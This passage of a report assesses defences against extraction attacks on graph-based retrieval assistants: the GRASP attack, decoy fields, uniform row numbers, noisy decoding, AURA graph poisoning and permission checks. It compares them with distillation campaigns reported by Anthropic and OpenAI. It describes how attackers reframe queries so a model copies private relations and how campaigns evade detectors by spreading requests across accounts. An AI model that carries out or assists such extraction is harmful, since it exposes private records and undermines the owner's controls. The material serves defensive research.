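How much a delay helps depends on what the attacker wants. The Enron graph has 20,361 entities, so asking three queries about each would take about 61,000 queries. At ten queries a minute, one account would need about four days. With a cap of 50 queries a day, it would need more than three years, although an attacker could save time by skipping entities whose relations had already turned up. The same cap would still allow three questions about each of 16 people on the first day. A daily cap can therefore make copying a whole graph impractical,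 but it does very little to protect any one person in it. It would also interrupt an analyst on a busy day, and Song and colleagues did not measure this disruption.

### Uniform identifiers and decoy fields

Song and colleagues also designed two defences that change how retrieved records are presented to the model. GraphRAG passes relations to the model as a table with one numbered row per relation. Song and colleagues' attack, GRASP, relies partly on these numbers to keep the model from mixing up or inventing records. When they removed this feature from GRASP, its precision fell from 64.9% to 34.4% and its F1 from 65.6 to 40.1.

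The first defence, ID Alignment, gives every row the same number. A model reporting many relations at once is then more likely to link entities from different records. This should have little effect on ordinary answers, because few people ask about row numbers.

The second defence, Decoy, adds two fields containing the names of the wrong entities. The system prompt tells the model that these fields are for internal use and must not appear in answers. Two relations from Reyes's records might look like this with both defences in place:

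| Row | Decoy source | Decoy destination | True source | Relation | True destination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Northgate | Payroll system | Dana Reyes | reports to | Tom Hale |
| 1 | Tom Hale | Legal team | Dana Reyes | approves payments to | Northgate |

In the real table, the decoy fields have plausible names and no warning label. When a user asks an ordinary question, the model usually follows the developer's instruction and answers from the true fields. An extraction query includes its own instructions for handling the records, which compete with the developer's. The model then tends to copy from the decoys, so the attacker receives false relations stated neatly and confidently.

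The next table gives the results for GRASP. In every row, the model also had the non-disclosure rule in its system prompt. Answer quality is the overlap in wording between the model's answers to 200 ordinary questions and the reference answers.

| Defence | GPT-4o-mini: precision / recall / F1 | GPT-4o-mini: answer quality | Qwen3 30B: precision / recall / F1 | Qwen3 30B: answer quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
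| Rule only | 64.9 / 66.4 / 65.6 | 27.5 | 70.8 / 76.0 / 73.3 | 28.0 |
| Uniform identifiers | 43.4 / 51.3 / 47.0 | 27.7 | 52.7 / 65.7 / 58.4 | 28.3 |
| Decoys | 10.1 / 25.5 / 14.5 | 27.4 | 18.0 / 58.4 / 27.4 | 28.0 |
| Both | 12.7 / 24.8 / 16.8 | 27.7 | 9.1 / 52.9 / 15.5 | 27.2 |

Decoys reduced F1 far more than any query screen or retrieval filter did, with almost no loss of answer quality. Adding uniform identifiers to the decoys did not reduce F1 further on GPT-4o-mini, but it did on Qwen3. Also adding the instruction to reject extraction attempts lowered Qwen3's F1 only slightly more, to 14.8.

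The leak on Qwen3 was large despite the low F1. With both defences on, the attack still recovered 52.9% of the true relations, and F1 was low because the attack also reported about ten false relations for each true one. For a target with 13 relations, the attacker would have a list of roughly 75, about seven of them real. That list would be useless to a rival who wanted a clean database, but someone who wanted to know which suppliers Reyes deals with could check the names against other sources and discard the ones that made no sense.

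Song and colleagues also tried decoys against four overt requests, with no non-disclosure rule in place. F1 fell by 85% on average, to 4.4, so the defence is not specific to GRASP. However, none of these attacks was adapted to decoys. The model must be able to tell true fields from false ones to answer ordinary questions, and an attacker who learned of the scheme would look for the same distinction. The mid-teens scores are therefore best read as results against an attacker who does not know about the defence. Song and colleagues did not test an attacker who does, which would be much more informative.

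Decoys could also mislead legitimate users. An auditor who asks for a list of every supplier Reyes approves is making the kind of request that draws out the false fields. If a query screen blocked the request, the auditor would know it had failed, but a decoy would put wrong names in the audit without any warning. It is hard to tell from the 200 ordinary questions how often this would happen.

### Noise while the model writes

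Privacy-aware decoding acts later still, while the model is writing its answer. The model writes one token at a time, scoring every possible next token before choosing one. The method adds random noise to these scores wherever it estimates that a token is likely to leak private text, which makes the model more likely to choose a different token. A provider needs access to the scores to use this method, so Song and colleagues tested it only on Qwen3.

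The test covered six noise settings. The mildest reduced GRASP's F1 from 75.4 to 71.9 and answer quality from 26.9 to 25.8. The setting judged most plausible in practice left an F1 of 70.0 and cut answer quality by 13.8%, to 23.2. At the strongest setting, answer quality fell to 3.3, too low for the assistant to be useful, while the attack still had an F1 of 53.2.

The method adds noise to the passages where a model is less confident, on the assumption that models are less confident when they disclose private text than when they answer normally. Song and colleagues found that Qwen3 was highly confident in both cases, unlike smaller, older models such as Llama 2 7B. When confidence is similar in both cases, the method cannot identify which words to disturb. A task-reframed query probably makes this worse, because copying a relation from a table is an easy task with one obvious answer.

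### Graphs that are useless when stolen

In *Making Theft Useless*, Wang and colleagues describe a defense against someone who steals the database file. Their system, AURA, puts false information in the stored graph, whereas decoys put it in front of the answering model. AURA first looks for the smallest set of entities such that every relation in the graph involves at least one of them. If Reyes's three relations were the whole graph, Reyes alone would be enough. Above about 150,000 entities, finding the exact set becomes too slow, so AURA uses an approximation.

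For each chosen entity, AURA uses one model to generate false relations that fit the structure of the graph, and a language model to generate false entities with similar names and copied neighbourhoods. It then keeps the candidate that most changes a Graph RAG system's answers. Every entity and relation, true or false, also carries an encrypted label, which the legitimate service decrypts with its secret key to identify the false records.

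Wang and colleagues tested this on four public datasets with four answering models. Systems using the stolen copy gave wrong answers to 94% to 96% of the questions that systems using the clean graph had answered correctly. The legitimate service gave the same answers as before and took at most 14% longer. Attempts to clean the stolen graph raised accuracy to no more than 17.7%. Some answers, such as a film's release year, stayed correct because the model could give them without the graph, which suggests the method would work even better on private records.

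AURA has an advantage over decoy fields because its protection depends on a secret key rather than on the attacker not knowing the method. But it doesn't protect against extraction through the chat window. Someone who patiently questioned the assistant would get a smaller but much more accurate copy than someone who stole the graph itself. A company worried about both theft and extraction would need a separate defence for each.

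### Withholding records the user may not read

Permission-aware retrieval removes records that a particular user has no right to read. Let R(q) be the relations retrieved for a query and P(u) the relations that user u may read. The model receives only the relations in both sets:

Rᵤ(q) = R(q) ∩ P(u).

The system has to apply the same check to the retrieved entities and source texts, since either can reveal a relation. If it does, and the permissions are correct, nothing outside P(u) can leak through the retrieved records, however the user words the query. No query screen can guarantee this, because a screen can misjudge a query. If an attacker steals the password to an account that has permission to read 5% of the Enron graph's 28,387 relations, the attacker can extract at most about 1,400 of them through that account.

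Permission checks are harder to get right in graphs. Suppose a marketing contractor may read about Northgate but not about payment approvals. A search that starts at Northgate could follow an edge to Reyes, who approves its invoices, so checking only the starting entity would let the approval through. Xu and colleagues give no test results for Retrieval Pivot, which checks every such step, or for AC-RAG, which adds fine-grained authorisation to RAG. They warn that privacy controls commonly reduce usefulness, speed or retrieval quality. Song and colleagues left permission checks out of their comparison, so there is no F1 score to compare with the filters' scores.

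Graph construction also makes permissions difficult to assign, because the emails that GraphRAG merges into one record may have had different readers. Giving the merged record the strictest permissions of any of its sources is safe, but it would hide facts from people who could have read them in the original email. Storing separate versions for different groups of readers avoids this, but makes the graph larger and harder to maintain.

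Permission checks still cannot stop an authorised user from copying everything in P(u), which for an auditor may be most of the graph. The checks allow each relation regardless of how many the user has already collected, so a finance analyst who collects every approval in an afternoon passes just like one who looks up one a day.

### Evidence from deployed services

The graph-extraction results described so far all come from systems that researchers set up themselves. Song and colleagues present two "real-world cases", but both come from their own tests on public datasets. One is the patient with kidney stones. In the other, the attack recovered relations showing that an Enron executive went on leave during a change of chief financial officer and later resigned. It also recovered the names of five colleagues who attended confidential meetings with the executive. The people and events were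 real, but the cases don't show how often outsiders extract graphs from working services or how a company might notice.

The nearest field evidence concerns model distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of another. Developers routinely do this with their own models, but in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI described campaigns by competitors who distilled their models without permission. As in knowledge-graph extraction, the attackers sent requests through the normal interface and assembled something valuable from the answers. In a campaign that OpenAI traced back to July, the operators sought the model's internal record of its reasoning. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* reports that they obtained the reasoning by manipulating their exchanges with the model, without compromising a database or breaking the company's encryption.

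Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the most detail about how a company recognised distillation campaigns. It attributes more than 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese AI companies.

| Company | Exchanges | Evidence Anthropic reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Synchronised traffic, identical usage patterns and shared payment methods across accounts |
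| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata, shared infrastructure, and timing that fitted the company's product plans |

Only some of this evidence concerns the content of the requests. Anthropic gives an example of a prompt that tells the model to act as an expert data analyst and asks for well-reasoned findings. A query screen would have no reason to block it, and many paying customers write similar prompts. It became suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of it tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

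The attackers tried to hide this pattern. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with unrelated traffic from other customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. Moonshot used several types of account, which made its campaign harder to recognise as a single operation. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release, so a detector that monitored only one model would have missed much of the campaign.

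In a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) advise developers to look for further account-level signals: usage out of proportion to the account's subscription, new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and individual accounts with the throughput of a large company. They also recommend comparing activity across model developers, cloud platforms and resellers, because attackers spread their requests to avoid standing out in any one place.

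OpenAI also uses both levels of control. Its *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes safeguards on individual requests and responses alongside investigations of coordinated campaigns. 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) reports that the company bans whole networks of linked accounts, from thousands to tens of thousands in a week.

These are the companies' accounts of attacks on their own products, and the attributions deserve some caution. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI linked part of the July campaign to Moonshot without offering hard evidence. For a graph owner, though, what exposed a campaign matters more than who ran it.

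### How well the defences worked

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates from early evidence that new methods cut the data distillers harvest by 90% to 99%. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) adds that the classifiers wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of requests, though customers may have to pay for wrongly blocked requests. At that rate, a company assistant handling 10,000 queries a day would wrongly block fewer than ten of them.

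This is a far better result than the detectors in *Silent Leaks* had against ordinary questions. The better of those detectors caught 3% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate, but the two results are hard to compare directly. Anthropic can only count the harvesting it recognises, so the true reduction may be smaller. Its classifiers target requests that are more distinctive than ordinary questions, such as attempts to draw out the model's reasoning. Anthropic also had millions of real attack requests to learn from, which no graph owner is likely to have.

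Developers also try to make what the attacker collects less useful. OpenAI gives users a summary of the model's reasoning and withholds the exact record. 新智元 described a test in which student models trained on the exact record generally did better on cybersecurity benchmarks than those trained on summaries and final answers. A graph owner would gain less from this approach because a short fact such as "Reyes reports to Hale" can't be summarized without naming Hale, whereas a summary of a long chain of reasoning omits most of the steps.

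NSA, CISA and FBI go further and advise developers to alter their models' answers subtly when they suspect distillation. This resembles the decoy defence, but decoys may not keep working against attackers with this much at stake. The advisory reports that the companies doing the distilling already run quality checks to detect such countermeasures, and that their software switches automatically to another route when one is blocked. An altered answer could also do more harm in a company assistant than in a general chatbot, since a wrongly suspected employee might send a payment to the wrong supplier.

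### How far the comparison holds

Distillation campaigns differ from graph extraction most in volume. Training a model takes millions of answers, and that volume exposed the campaigns. They averaged about 670 exchanges per account, with 16 million exchanges across 24,000 accounts. GRASP used at most ten queries per target, so 670 queries would cover 67 people, or more than 220 at three queries each. An attacker interested in one executive would generate no unusual traffic.

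Someone copying a whole graph would be easier to notice. When Song and colleagues let GRASP continue from each target to its neighbours, and then to their neighbours, it found thousands more relations, but F1 fell to 52.5 at two steps and 33.8 at three. The attacker therefore has to send more queries for less accurate results, and those queries follow a path through the graph that few employees would have reason to take.

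The signals that connect accounts also depend on who the users are. A company that sells access to its graph, such as the drug company in Wang and colleagues' example, has customers who sign up and pay, so shared payment details and bursts of activity from new accounts would be worth monitoring. Those signals are missing for an internal assistant, whose users are employees with one account each, all on the same network and with no payment details to compare. However, the company knows every user's name and job, and an insider could not easily create a thousand more accounts. That removes the tactic that Anthropic and OpenAI found hardest to deal with, but none of their signals would detect an employee acting alone.

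A graph owner also has evidence that a model developer lacks, namely the exact list of relations in the graph. For a user u and a person t, the owner could calculate

coverage(u, t) = |D(u) ∩ E(t)| / |E(t)|,

where E(t) is every relation involving t and D(u) is every relation the system has disclosed to u. If Reyes has 13 relations and a user has learned ten of them over a month, coverage is 77%, however innocent each question looked. The owner could then block further answers about her or ask the user for a reason.

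D(u) is hard to measure. In Song and colleagues' tests, GraphRAG retrieved ten relations per query, so a single question about Reyes's manager could bring ten of her 13 relations into the context. If the owner counted retrieved relations, one ordinary question would set off the alarm. The owner has to count only the relations the answer discloses, which means identifying them in the model's own wording before the user receives the answer. The owner would also have to set a limit that a new colleague working closely with Reyes would not reach in the first week. Song and colleagues' usage controls counted queries and compared their wording but did not track coverage.
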